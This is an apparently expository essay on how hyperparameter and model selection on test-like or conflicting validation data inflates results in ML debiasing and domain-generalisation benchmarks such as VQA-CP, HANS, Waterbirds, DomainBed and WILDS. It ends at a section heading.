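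Authors did check in-domain accuracy, but they did so by training a second model with their method on VQA v2 and testing it on VQA v2, which hid the damage. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that call for different answers, so "yes" and "no" are about equally likely. A method that inverts answer frequencies therefore does little harm there. With λ = 12, accuracy fell by 2.7 points on VQA v2, compared with 10.5 points when the model trained on VQA-CP was tested on held-out questions from its own training distribution.

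Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same model on both kinds of data and concentrating on "other" questions. Progress on those questions is possible, since an earlier method from Teney's group, tuned on held-out training questions, raised accuracy on "other" test questions from 43.3% to 48.1% and lowered in-domain accuracy by less than a percentage point.

### What a separate validation set would fix

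Researchers who tuned on the VQA-CP test set reused the test questions, so luck could affect their scores, and they also learned the direction of the shift. A separate validation sample from the test distribution would fix the first problem but still reveal the direction of the shift, as most image benchmarks do.

Luck can explain very little of the regulariser's 16-point gain. Teney and colleagues report results for about ten values of λ, and choosing among so few settings does not produce a gain that large by chance. If they had split the test set in half, tuned on one half and reported results on the other, they would probably have chosen a similar λ and published a similar score. Keeping validation and test data separate would therefore not have been enough to make VQA-CP a valid test.

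Including aligned examples in the test would have helped more. On Waterbirds, a classifier that always predicted the opposite of what the background suggests would get every conflicting image right and every aligned image wrong. Its unbiased accuracy would be 50% and its worst-group accuracy zero, so tuning on the official validation set cannot reward inversion the way VQA-CP did. In the ColorMNIST experiments of Park and colleagues, however, colour agrees with the label in only 10% of test images. A classifier that inverted the colour cue would therefore have 90% average accuracy, though its worst-group accuracy would still be zero. Some debiasing papers report accuracy on conflicting examples alone, which also fails to penalise inversion.

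The lesson of VQA-CP therefore applies only in part. On VQA-CP, selecting on the shifted data produced models that were worse at the task. A model with high worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds does classify birds well on both backgrounds, however the researcher found it. But it is doubtful whether a developer who had never thought about backgrounds could have found it, because balancing backgrounds in a validation set requires knowing that backgrounds are the problem. This part of the objection holds even if no test image is ever reused.

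### Tuning on HANS

Researchers in natural language inference ran into the same difficulty with HANS, a test set that, like VQA-CP, has no validation set. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. In MNLI, a training set of 392,000 sentence pairs, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words is usually entailed, so word overlap is a spurious feature. In HANS, word overlap doesn't predict entailment. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", even though the second sentence reuses words from the first.

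Clark and colleagues debias a model by training it alongside a weak one that sees only the biased features, such as the share of words two texts have in common, so the main model gains little from learning what the weak one already covers. One variant adds a penalty, with an adjustable weight, to stop the main model from ignoring the weak one. Clark and colleagues say their set-up assumes no access to test-like examples, but they also say they chose the weight on the test set, as earlier work on visual question answering had done. They call this "an important caveat". They would have preferred to use a development set with a related but not identical shift, but none of their datasets had one.

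The caveat matters on VQA-CP, where the penalty raised test accuracy from 48.8% to 52.0% in results collected by Teney and colleagues. By the weights above, about 2.5 of those 3.2 points came from number questions. After retraining on VQA v2, the version with the penalty scored 7 points lower than the version without it.

Once one group selects on the test set, others have a reason to follow. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, multiply the loss on each example by (1 − b)^γ, where b is the probability that a bias-only model gives to the correct label. A larger γ discounts easily guessed examples more heavily. They had meant to leave γ at 2. But because Clark and colleagues had tuned on HANS, they did so too, "to provide a fair comparison", and the best of five values was 3:

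| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.5% | 61.9% |
| γ = 2, the default | 84.0% | 69.3% |
| γ = 3, chosen on HANS | 82.8% | 72.0% |

Of the 10.1 points gained, 2.7 came from tuning on the test set, which also lowered the MNLI score by more than a point. The effect of tuning was much milder than on VQA-CP, perhaps because HANS contains both entailed and non-entailed pairs, so a model cannot do well by simply reversing its usual predictions. This result comes from only one method, with five values tried for one setting.

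Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, chose not to tune on HANS. Their method, confidence regularisation, trains a model to be less confident on examples that are easy for a bias-only model. It has no hyperparameters, which they present as an advantage where development sets are lacking. They ran Clark and colleagues' adjustable method at its default weight, and it scored 64.9% on HANS, compared with 69.1% for confidence regularisation.

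Using a default setting doesn't make the comparison neutral, though. If the default is the weight that Clark and colleagues had picked on the test set, as seems likely, then knowledge of HANS still influenced the comparison. If it isn't, the rival method ran at a setting that nobody had chosen for this purpose. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) has a similar weakness. It selects hyperparameters by in-distribution accuracy for new experiments, but uses settings "known to work well" where earlier papers had already compared in- and out-of-distribution results. Reusing such settings can give researchers the benefit of tuning on a test set even if they never use it for tuning themselves.

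In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020), the same three researchers went further: they treated the bias as unknown and used HANS only for evaluation. To find biased examples, they trained a copy of the model on a tiny sample, on the theory that a model with little data learns surface patterns first. They tried sample sizes from 500 to 2,000 and one to five epochs, looking for a model that was 60–70% accurate on training examples outside that sample and made more than 90% of its predictions with high confidence. For MNLI, they settled on 2,000 examples and three epochs.

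Reweighting the training examples with the tiny model raised accuracy on HANS from 61.5% to 68.6%. Reweighting based on word overlap, which requires knowing the bias, did about as well, at 69.2%. Large gains on HANS evidently don't require tuning on HANS. But the researchers knew about HANS when they designed the method, and no rule about hyperparameters can remove that knowledge.

They also tested whether gains on HANS carry over to four other inference datasets, using confidence regularisation and no further tuning:

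| Dataset | Ordinary training | Bias known (word overlap) | Bias unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2% | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| RTE | 63.6% | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 58.6% | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| SciTail | 65.4% | +1.4 | +0.4 |

The model that targeted word overlap got worse on two of the four, while the other model improved slightly on all of them. The differences are small, but they are consistent with the objection that fitting a method to one known shift need not make it robust to others.

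The practice has continued since it was criticized. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) also selects its main setting on HANS, citing earlier work and the lack of a representative validation set, and likewise notes this as a caveat.

### Stopping early on the true labels

Research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves offers a clearer statement of the principle. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study the problem by analogy. A small model labels the data, making mistakes, and a larger model trains on those labels. They measure success as the performance gap recovered:

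PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on the true labels. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, scores 0.

When the gap between the two models is large, the student often improves at first and then gets worse as it learns the supervisor's mistakes, so the stopping point matters. Stopping when accuracy on the true labels was highest added about 5 percentage points of PGR on a task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. On language tasks, it added 15 points over training to the end and 10 over choosing the stopping point with the weak labels. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and say that it "does not constitute a valid method". Nobody has the true labels in the situation they are simulating.

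The parallel with debiasing is close. Weak labels correspond to in-distribution validation data, which share the flaws of the training data, and true labels correspond to conflicting examples. Burns and colleagues measure the student on separate test data, but the reason they give for ruling out early stopping is that the true labels would be missing, which would apply equally to a separate validation set.

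They are less strict about research than about methods. During development, they evaluated against the true labels many times, but as a safeguard they held back GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks. A debiasing researcher could similarly develop a method on Waterbirds, then freeze its settings before trying it on a dataset with a different spurious feature, as Vitry and colleagues did with CelebA.

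Later weak-to-strong experiments have kept the distinction. In *weak to strong*, EleutherAI's researchers use a validation set of weak labels to decide when to stop training the student, and use true labels only in the final test. They also stress that in practice somebody would still need a more reliable signal to verify that a model had generalised as hoped. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let AI agents develop methods with unlimited feedback from scores based on the true labels, then test whether the methods carry over to other datasets and to a production system. The methods transferred unevenly, and the researchers note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models on which they were found.

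## The case that tuning on conflicting examples is legitimate

Critics of tuning on conflicting examples imagine a developer who doesn't know which features the model might wrongly rely on. Researchers who defend the practice doubt that any method could reliably help such a developer, because training data alone doesn't always show which features a model should use. They also point out that many developers know more than this, and that a comparison can be fair as long as every method gets the same help.

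### When two features fit equally well

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Two very different classifiers fit it perfectly:

| Image | In the training data? | Classifier that uses the animal | Classifier that uses the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | yes | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | yes | camel | camel |
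| Cow on sand | no | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | no | camel | cow |

As with the coloured digits that had no conflicting examples, held-out training images can't distinguish the two classifiers, but one labelled photograph of a cow on sand can. More generally, two classifiers that are each wrong on at most a share ε of the training distribution can disagree on at most 2ε of it.

The right choice depends on what the classifier is for. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), whose first author, Damien Teney, also led the critique of VQA-CP, makes this point about BAR, the dataset of actions photographed in typical places. The same images and labels could equally define a task of recognising the places.

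Lee, Yao and Finn turned Waterbirds into a case of this kind by removing all 240 conflicting images from the training set. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two output heads. Both heads must fit the training labels, but their predictions must be nearly statistically independent on a second, unlabeled set of images, here the official validation set. DivDis then asks for the labels of a few images on which the heads disagree most (16 by default) and keeps the more accurate head. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Choosing in the same way between two independently trained networks gave only 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to use the background. Conflicting examples can help with selection only if training has produced a model worth selecting, so a good score after such tuning is still partly due to the training method.

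Waterbirds normally does have conflicting training images, and one might hope that these remove the ambiguity. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that they need not. In their example, a digit's shape agrees with its label 75% of the time and its colour agrees 85% of the time. The data come from two sources, pooled in equal parts, and two different processes could have produced them:

- The label depends on the shape, with 25% noise. Colour merely follows the label, 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.
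- The label depends on the colour, with 15% noise. Shape merely follows the label, 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

Both processes give identical pooled data. For instance, shape and colour both agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of examples either way. But a model should use shape in the first case and colour in the second.

Lin and colleagues built a dataset for each process, with test sets in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. They compared ERM and LfF with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and EIIL, which are both designed to find features whose relation to the label is the same in every source. IRM must be given the source of each example, while EIIL estimates it from the behaviour of an ERM model.

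| Method | Knows the sources? | Test accuracy, shape is right | Test accuracy, colour is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Every method without source labels fails on one of the two datasets. EIIL looks excellent when tested only on the usual dataset, where shape is the right feature, because its built-in assumption happens to hold there. Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that whenever spurious features correlate with the label, some other division into stable and spurious features could have produced the same data. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) likewise concludes that splitting the training data into inferred groups is not enough without further assumptions.

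So it is unreasonable to demand that a debiasing method use no outside information or assumptions at all. It doesn't follow that the information has to come from conflicting validation examples. LfF and JTT assume that a biased model will mostly learn the spurious feature, and Lin and colleagues use side information such as the time or place at which somebody recorded each example. Lee, Yao and Finn suggest that a person could inspect heat maps of the image regions each head uses, which requires no labels on shifted data. (Whether automatic selection can work without group labels is a separate question.)

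The ambiguity is also milder in the official Waterbirds data, because the labels have little noise and the training set already contains conflicting images, which are evidence that the background doesn't define the label. Tuning on the official validation set adds to that evidence, whereas in the cow and camel example a conflicting image would be the only evidence.

### What group labels cost and who has them

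*Evading the Simplicity Bias* notes that many methods need extra information about every training example, while model selection needs it only for the validation examples. The sizes that Park and colleagues list for five benchmarks show how much labelling this saves:

| Dataset | Task and spurious feature | Training examples | Validation examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird type; background | 4,795 | 1,199 | 4.0 |
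| CelebA | hair colour; gender | 162,770 | 19,867 | 8.2 |
| MetaShift | cat or dog; indoors or outdoors | 2,276 | 349 | 6.5 |
| CivilComments | toxic comments; mentions of demographic groups | 148,304 | 24,278 | 6.1 |
| MultiNLI | entailment; negation words | 206,175 | 82,462 | 2.5 |

The reduction in labelling is real but smaller than the phrase "a small validation set" suggests. Tuning on all of CelebA's validation data requires group labels for almost 20,000 portraits. DivDis uses only 16 labels, but it also needs unlabelled images in which the correlation is broken.

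*Fishr* (2021) argues that selecting on test-like data is also the more realistic procedure, because users would label a few samples and check that a new algorithm works before deploying it. The paper's method penalises differences between training domains in the variance of the model's gradients, and a setting λ controls the penalty's strength. A small λ, which should make the method behave like ERM, is best if the correlations specific to each domain still hold after deployment, but λ should be large if they turn out to be harmful. Selecting on training-like data tends to favour a small λ in either case.

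That seems right for many applications, and a developer who does this is no longer in the situation the critics describe. But the check reveals a problem only if the sample includes conflicting examples, and a few hundred ordinary photographs of cows might contain no cow on a road.

In medicine and fairness research, people often know which groups matter before training a model. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) note in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic distribution shifts, that a developer should know which hospital each patient in the training data came from. Demographic labels are harder to get, and a company may have them for only some of its users. In CivilComments, the groups are comments that mention particular demographics. The aim is to do well on every group, so measuring each group's accuracy during tuning looks like ordinary good practice.

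However, known groups can't substitute for unknown ones. *Diversify and Disambiguate* mentions a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain inserted to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain and then do badly on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Tuning for equal accuracy across hospitals would not reveal this failure if drains were equally common in all of them.

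Low accuracy on a known group may also be unrelated to spurious features. Koh and colleagues used data on police stops in New York to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. The model did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up over 90% of the data. Training separate models for the groups with the worst results did not reduce the gap. They think the gap may reflect noisier data caused by biased policing. Worst-group validation accuracy would measure the gap correctly, but better debiasing settings would probably not close it.

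### Out-of-distribution validation as official policy

WILDS officially uses out-of-distribution validation data for model selection. In its wildlife dataset, for example, the training, validation and test photographs come from three separate sets of cameras. Koh and colleagues chose hyperparameters and stopping points on the validation cameras, and they ask other developers to do the same and keep the test set for the final evaluation. Most of the datasets also include validation or test data from the training distribution, but official model selection doesn't use it. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that even ERM then implicitly uses information about domains, though they describe the effect as very mild.

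They checked this by tuning ERM both ways on six datasets. The table gives results on the shifted test set:

| Dataset | What is new in the test set | Measure | Tuned on training-like data | Tuned on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | hospital | accuracy | 65.8% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam (animals) | cameras | macro F1 | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| FMoW (land use) | years | worst-region accuracy | 31.9% | 32.8% |
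| PovertyMap (wealth) | countries | worst-case correlation | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Amazon (reviews) | users | 10th-percentile accuracy | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| Py150 (code) | code repositories | accuracy | 67.9% | 67.9% |

Tuning on shifted data gave similar or slightly better results. The gain exceeded about one point only on the hospital dataset, where results varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 4.9 and 6.4 points) that the gain is uncertain.

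Defenders can cite WILDS as a precedent, but these numbers are weak evidence about Waterbirds. A new hospital uses different scanners and staining, but most of what helps a model recognise tumours in the old hospitals should also help in the new one. Settings that do well on data like the training data therefore tend to do well on the shifted data, and the two validation sets lead to similar choices. The validation hospital also differs from the test hospital, so tuning on it gives only indirect information about the test hospital.

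A reversed correlation is different because the feature most helpful in training is the most harmful at test time. *Fishr* reports results on a two-class version of coloured digits from DomainBed, a benchmark of domain shifts. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of examples in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. V-REx, the third method in the table, penalises differences in loss between training domains.

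| Method | Selected on training-like data | Selected on test-like data |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 28.7% |
| V-REx | 9.8% | 59.9% |
| Fishr | 10.1% | 58.9% |

When selected on training-like data, all three models score about 10%, as would a classifier that used only colour. Selection on test-like data adds 19 points for ERM and about 50 for the other two. The same kind of validation hardly mattered in WILDS, but here it accounts for nearly all the improvement over the colour-only score.

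Waterbirds is closer to the digits in this respect, although its correlation disappears in the official validation and test sets instead of reversing. CivilComments is the WILDS dataset most like Waterbirds, because it is the only one in which all the test groups occur in training and nothing else changes. Koh and colleagues left CivilComments out of their comparison because its validation set already has the same distribution as its training set. For a shift like the one in Waterbirds, WILDS uses group labels but does not add conflicting examples to the validation data. This is a precedent for how people tune on CelebA, but a much weaker one for tuning on the balanced Waterbirds validation set.

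### The same data and the same budget for everyone

Suppose that tuning on conflicting examples does make scores higher than a developer could expect in practice. If it raises all of them in the same way, the ranking of methods could still be informative. Park and colleagues defend selecting every method by worst-group accuracy on this ground. Their list sorts 19 methods by the group labels each one uses:

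| Group labels in training | Group labels in validation or held-out data | Number of methods | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 6 | Group DRO |
| no | yes, for validation | 4 | JTT, LfF |
| no | yes, to retrain the last layer | 1 | DFR |
| no | no | 8 | ERM |

Park and colleagues do not treat all 19 methods as direct competitors. Their main-text comparisons cover only ERM and methods that use group labels throughout, and the rest are in an appendix. Giving every method the same access to group labels during selection evidently doesn't make up for differences in access during training.

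*Diversify and Disambiguate* defends DivDis's use of labels with a similar argument. LfF and JTT already used labelled data from the test distribution for tuning, so using a few such labels to choose between two heads gives DivDis no information that those methods lacked.

Fairness of this kind also requires an equal search over each method's settings. *Fishr* follows the DomainBed protocol, in which every method gets 20 random combinations of settings per test domain and the whole procedure runs three times. Koh and colleagues tuned the general settings for ERM and reused them for three robust training methods. They tried three or four penalty strengths for two of these and left the third, Group DRO, at its default. The three methods generally failed to beat ERM, except on CivilComments, but a fuller search might have helped them.

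Copying baseline results from earlier work causes a further problem. Park and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds for their method and 69.1% for ERM, a lead of 22 points, but they took the ERM figure from an earlier benchmark. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from ERM, which would reduce the lead to less than 6 points, although the training set-ups differ.

Even when every method gets the same search budget, a small budget can put a method with many settings at a disadvantage. In the image experiments of Park and colleagues, every method has a learning rate and a batch size to tune. ERM has no other settings, Group DRO and LfF each have one, JTT has two and the new method has three. Suppose that a fifth of the range of each extra setting works well, and that a good result requires all of them to be in that fifth. Twenty random combinations will then include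 a good one 99% of the time with one extra setting, 56% with two and 15% with three.

However, conflicting validation examples can help debiasing methods more than ERM. A debiasing setting directly controls how strongly a method counteracts the spurious feature, so these examples can improve that choice a lot. ERM has only general settings to tune, such as the learning rate and the stopping point. The benefit also varies among debiasing methods. On Waterbirds, choosing settings by worst-group instead of average accuracy added 34 points for LfF but less than 5 for DivDis. Equal access to the conflicting examples is a sensible minimum for a fair comparison, but the ranking could still change without them.

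### Measuring what a method can reach

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* takes the most permissive position. It trains a collection of models with a penalty that pushes them to rely on different features, then reports the accuracy of whichever model does best on the test set. The paper defends this oracle selection by treating training good models and finding them as separate problems. The reported accuracy shows what would be "achievable with an optimal selection strategy", even if no such strategy exists yet.

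This can answer a question that a stricter test would hide. In one experiment, each image consists of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph of an object. All four blocks predict the label in training. The researchers then made four test sets, each with only one informative block. The table shows the best accuracy that any model in a collection reached on each test set:

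| Collection | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 96 models with the diversity penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

All the ordinary models relied on the digit and did no better than chance without it, so no selection rule could have found one that used the object. The collections differ in size, but even 8 models with the penalty reached 82.1% on house numbers.

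The gains are much smaller on BAR, where picking the best model helps as much as the method does. In a collection of 64 ordinary models, the average accuracy was 62.0% and the best was 64.9%. With the diversity penalty, the average was 64.4% and the best was 67.1%. The gain is a little over 2 points whether we compare the averages or the best models. Comparing the new method's best model with the ordinary average would give a gain of 5 points, more than half of which would come from selection.

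Since the researchers chose the best model on the test set, luck could explain some of its score. They checked for this with PACS, which contains photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings of the same kinds of object. They took the model that did best on paintings and used it to detect horses and people in a different image collection. Its area under the ROC curve, a measure of ranking quality, was 79.7, compared with 74.6 for the best ordinary model. The selected model was apparently better in general, so luck doesn't fully explain its score on paintings.

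*Evading the Simplicity Bias* also argues that this kind of selection is already common but hidden, because methods that don't improve test results tend not to get published. That is a good reason to make selection explicit, but the best result from a collection still isn't comparable with an ordinary result. Adding candidates can raise the best result but never lower it, so a fair comparison has to fix the number of candidates.

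Even then, the method with the higher maximum isn't always the better one to use. Suppose half of one method's settings give 90% worst-group accuracy and the other half give 60%, while a second method gives 85% at every setting. A developer with enough conflicting examples to find the good settings should prefer the first method, but one who has to pick settings at random can expect 75% from the first and 85% from the second.

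## The case for reporting results under both kinds of validation

A developer who has conflicting examples and one who has none need different results from the same experiment. A paper can give both by selecting models once on data like the training set and once on data with many conflicting examples, and labelling each result with the kind of data used for selection. The idea comes mostly from research on domain generalisation, where the training data come from several known sources, or domains, such as hospitals or drawing styles, and the test data come from a new one.

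### Model selection as part of the method

Domain generalisation had the same problem that Lee and colleagues later found in debiasing. Many papers didn't say how they had chosen their settings, so readers couldn't rule out that they had used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that researchers were wrong to treat selection as a detail of experimental design. Choosing settings is itself a learning problem, and like any learning problem it requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. They make two recommendations:

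- Whoever proposes an algorithm should also specify how to select its settings. Without a selection rule, the algorithm is incomplete.
- Researchers should label oracle results as such and state how they limited access to the test domain. With unlimited access, they could simply train on it.

An incomplete algorithm can still be a useful step towards a better one, and oracle selection is then a reasonable way to evaluate it. But it is unfair to compare its oracle result with that of a baseline selected without an oracle.

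Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested three selection rules:

| Rule | Procedure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Hold out part of every training domain, pool these parts and pick the model with the highest accuracy on them | The test data resemble the training data |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | For each combination of settings, train several models, each without one of the training domains, and average their accuracy on the missing domains; retrain the best combination on all of them | The training and test domains are random draws from one population of domains |
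| Test-domain validation (oracle) | Pick the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test domain | Labelled test-domain data are available |

Training-domain validation is in-distribution validation under another name.

The DomainBed testbed initially had nine algorithms and seven image datasets. Its search protocol, which *Fishr* later followed, tried 20 random combinations of settings per test domain and ran the search three times. Each search used new settings, initial weights and data splits, because one method can beat another through a lucky search alone. The whole study required training 45,900 networks. The training-domain and oracle rules can choose from the same networks, and together they would have needed only 16,740 (9 algorithms, 31 test domains, 20 combinations and 3 repeats). Adding an oracle column to a paper therefore requires some extra scoring but no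 extra training.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 oracle queries per search, one for each combination of settings. They trained every network for the same number of steps, without early stopping, and used the oracle to score only the final checkpoint. A choice among 20 candidates can reveal at most 4.3 bits about the test domain, compared with 14 bits for the much larger search by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues. (Another way to limit this information, borrowed from differential privacy, is to add random noise to each validation accuracy before the researcher sees it.) Even with the limits they set, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods.

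### Coloured digits under each rule

The rules' results differ most on the two-class version of Colored MNIST, the dataset on which Fishr and V-REx gained about 50 points from oracle selection. Digits 0 to 4 are labelled 0 and digits 5 to 9 are labelled 1, but the experimenter then flips a random quarter of the labels. Someone who read every digit correctly would therefore match only 75% of the labels. Colour matches the noisy label 90%, 80% or 10% of the time, depending on the domain.

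Suppose the first two domains are for training and the third is for testing. A classifier that uses only colour gets 85% on the training domains, compared with 75% for one that uses only shape. Using both does no better than colour alone, because colour is more often right when they disagree. In the test domain, the colour classifier drops to 10% and the shape classifier stays at 75%. Colour, the spurious feature, is the better predictor in training because of the label noise. Without that noise, shape would be right every time.

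Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, tries to learn features for which one classifier is optimal in every training domain. The usual version minimises

Σ [ R_e(f) + λ · (dR_e(w · f)/dw at w = 1)² ], summed over training domains e

Here R_e(f) is the loss of model f in domain e, and w is a dummy multiplier on the model's output. If the derivative is not zero, making the model more or less confident would lower its loss in that domain, so the model isn't optimal there.

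A colour classifier should be 90% confident in the first domain and 80% confident in the second, so no single confidence level suits both and its penalty stays above zero. A shape classifier should be 75% confident in both, so its penalty can reach zero. The ordinary loss is therefore lower for colour, while the penalty is lower for shape, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the loss. With λ = 0, IRM is the same as ERM.

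The table shows test accuracy for both methods with each of the three domains as the test domain:

| Colour agrees with label in test domain | ERM, training-domain validation | IRM, training-domain validation | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| 80% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Average | 52.0% | 51.8% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

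Only the 10% row depends on the selection rule. In the other two rows, the training data includes the reversed domain, so colour agrees with the label only 45% or 50% of the time overall, and ordinary training produces a model that uses shape.

With training-domain validation, IRM scores 51.8% and plain ERM scores 52.0%, so these results alone would make IRM look useless. With oracle validation, IRM leads by almost 12 points on average and by 35 in the reversed domain, which alone would suggest that it largely solves the problem. Reporting both shows that IRM can produce a model that relies mostly on shape and comes within 10 points of the 75% ceiling, but that developers cannot identify this model using validation data from the training domains, because a colour classifier scores higher on that data. ERM seldom produces such a model. In the reversed domain, even the best of 20 ERM models,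 as chosen by the oracle, scores 30%, which is worse than chance. IRM is therefore worth trying for a developer who has some labelled data from the new domain, but on a problem like this one it offers no benefit without such data.

Mixing the two rules would exaggerate IRM's advantage. In the reversed domain, IRM with oracle selection beats ERM with training-domain validation by 55 points, but ERM would close 20 points of that gap if it also used oracle selection. The second recommendation is meant to prevent such comparisons.

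Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation did even worse here. It left both methods at 10% in the reversed domain and lowered ERM's accuracy in the other two domains from about 73% to 46%. This is probably because each model in the cross-validation trains on a single domain, where colour is the best predictor, and then fails on the held-out domain if colour is reversed there. A model that has learned almost nothing gets about 50% on the held-out domain, so cross-validation selects it instead.

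Colored MNIST is also an extreme case. Across all seven datasets, ERM averages 67.0% and IRM 66.0% under training-domain validation, while IRM leads slightly under oracle validation, 69.2% to 68.9%. Without Colored MNIST, ERM would lead under both rules, by 1.1 and 1.8 points. No method beat ERM's overall average by more than a point under any of the three rules.

### Papers that report more than one rule

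The two-column format has spread to work on spurious features. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* reports results under in-distribution selection, oracle selection, and a third rule that validates on groups inferred from the training data. One of its datasets has digits with two spurious features, colour and the position of a small black patch, which agree with the label 90% and 70% of the time in training. Neither is informative in the test set. Shape again agrees with the label 75% of the time.

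The paper proposes a method called SCILL, which splits the training data into groups within which the spurious features no longer predict the label, and balances the labels across groups. Its main rival is EIIL, which also infers groups. With the IRM penalty for both, test accuracy was:

| Method | In-distribution selection | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.6% | 54.5% |
| EIIL | 50.6% | 63.6% |
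| SCILL | 62.5% | 67.5% |

EIIL is no better than ERM in the first column but leads it by 9 points in the second, which uses oracle validation. SCILL's lead over EIIL shrinks from 12 points in the first column to 4 in the second. Reporting only the oracle results would have hidden most of SCILL's advantage, which is that it depends less on oracle validation for model selection.

The paper also gives each selected model's accuracy on in-distribution validation data. For SCILL, this is 79.7% with in-distribution selection and 71.5% with oracle selection. A model that used only shape could not exceed about 75%, so the model selected on in-distribution data must still be using colour or the patch. With real data nobody knows this limit, but a developer could still see from the difference how much in-distribution accuracy they would lose by choosing the oracle-selected model.

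The search covered 64 combinations of settings for the methods with a penalty (four learning rates, four penalty weights and four starting times for the penalty), but only four learning rates for ERM. Some of EIIL's 9-point lead over ERM under the oracle might come from having more candidates.

#### Best epoch and last epoch

Many debiasing papers train for a fixed number of epochs and report results from the best one. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment*, do the same in their main results to allow comparison with earlier work. But they concede that some of these results are "excessively optimistic", because someone who doesn't know the bias cannot tell when to stop training. They therefore also report results from the last epoch.

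Their method first estimates which training examples are conflicting. It then reweights the aligned examples at every training step, so that both kinds contribute about equally to the update. The table compares its unbiased accuracy with that of LfF:

| Dataset | LfF, best epoch | LfF, last epoch | New method, best epoch | New method, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 2% conflicting | 86.7% | 75.1% | 89.5% | 88.9% |
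| Waterbirds, with balanced classes | 80.4% | 76.9% | 86.1% | 85.5% |
| CelebA | 84.4% | 61.0% | 89.5% | 87.4% |

On CelebA, the new method leads LfF by 5 points at the best epoch and by 26 at the last. The lead grows mostly because LfF gets worse late in training, which a table of best epochs would not show. Reporting the last epoch takes no extra work and needs no validation data. The result may differ from one chosen by in-distribution validation, though, because a developer who noticed LfF's ordinary validation accuracy falling might have stopped training earlier.

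#### Rules that depend on the shift

In *WOODS*, a benchmark of ten time-series datasets, Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) compare different model-selection rules for each type of shift. When the test domain is new, such as a different brand of sensor, they compare training-domain validation with selection on the test domain. When every domain occurs in training but some are rare, they compare selection by average accuracy with selection by worst-domain accuracy. Waterbirds and CelebA belong to the second type, so the natural pair for them is selection by average accuracy and selection by worst-group accuracy.

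Three of the datasets are synthetic and have the same percentages as the coloured digits. In one, for instance, each signal combines a high frequency, which plays the part of shape, and a low one, which plays the part of colour. The table gives average test accuracy over the three synthetic datasets:

| Method | Training-domain validation | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 23.7% |
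| Group DRO | 10.2% | 26.6% |
| IRM | 10.1% | 54.1% |
| V-REx | 10.0% | 54.7% |

This is the same pattern as in DomainBed, with different data and different networks. On five real datasets, however, IRM and V-REx are less accurate than ERM under both validation rules. Training-domain validation gives ERM 66.4%, IRM 62.6% and V-REx 59.6%. A stricter oracle, which may choose among settings by test accuracy but must take each run's checkpoint from training-domain validation, gives 68.3%, 63.2% and 60.6%. An oracle result on synthetic data shows that a method can work when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold on other data.

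Gagnon-Audet and colleagues also estimate the attainable accuracy by training ERM on all domains, including the test domain. On the frequency dataset, this gives 74.5%. V-REx's oracle result there is 63.7%, about 11 points below that estimate. Without the estimate for comparison, a reader might simply consider the result mediocre.

#### Aligned accuracy at both checkpoints

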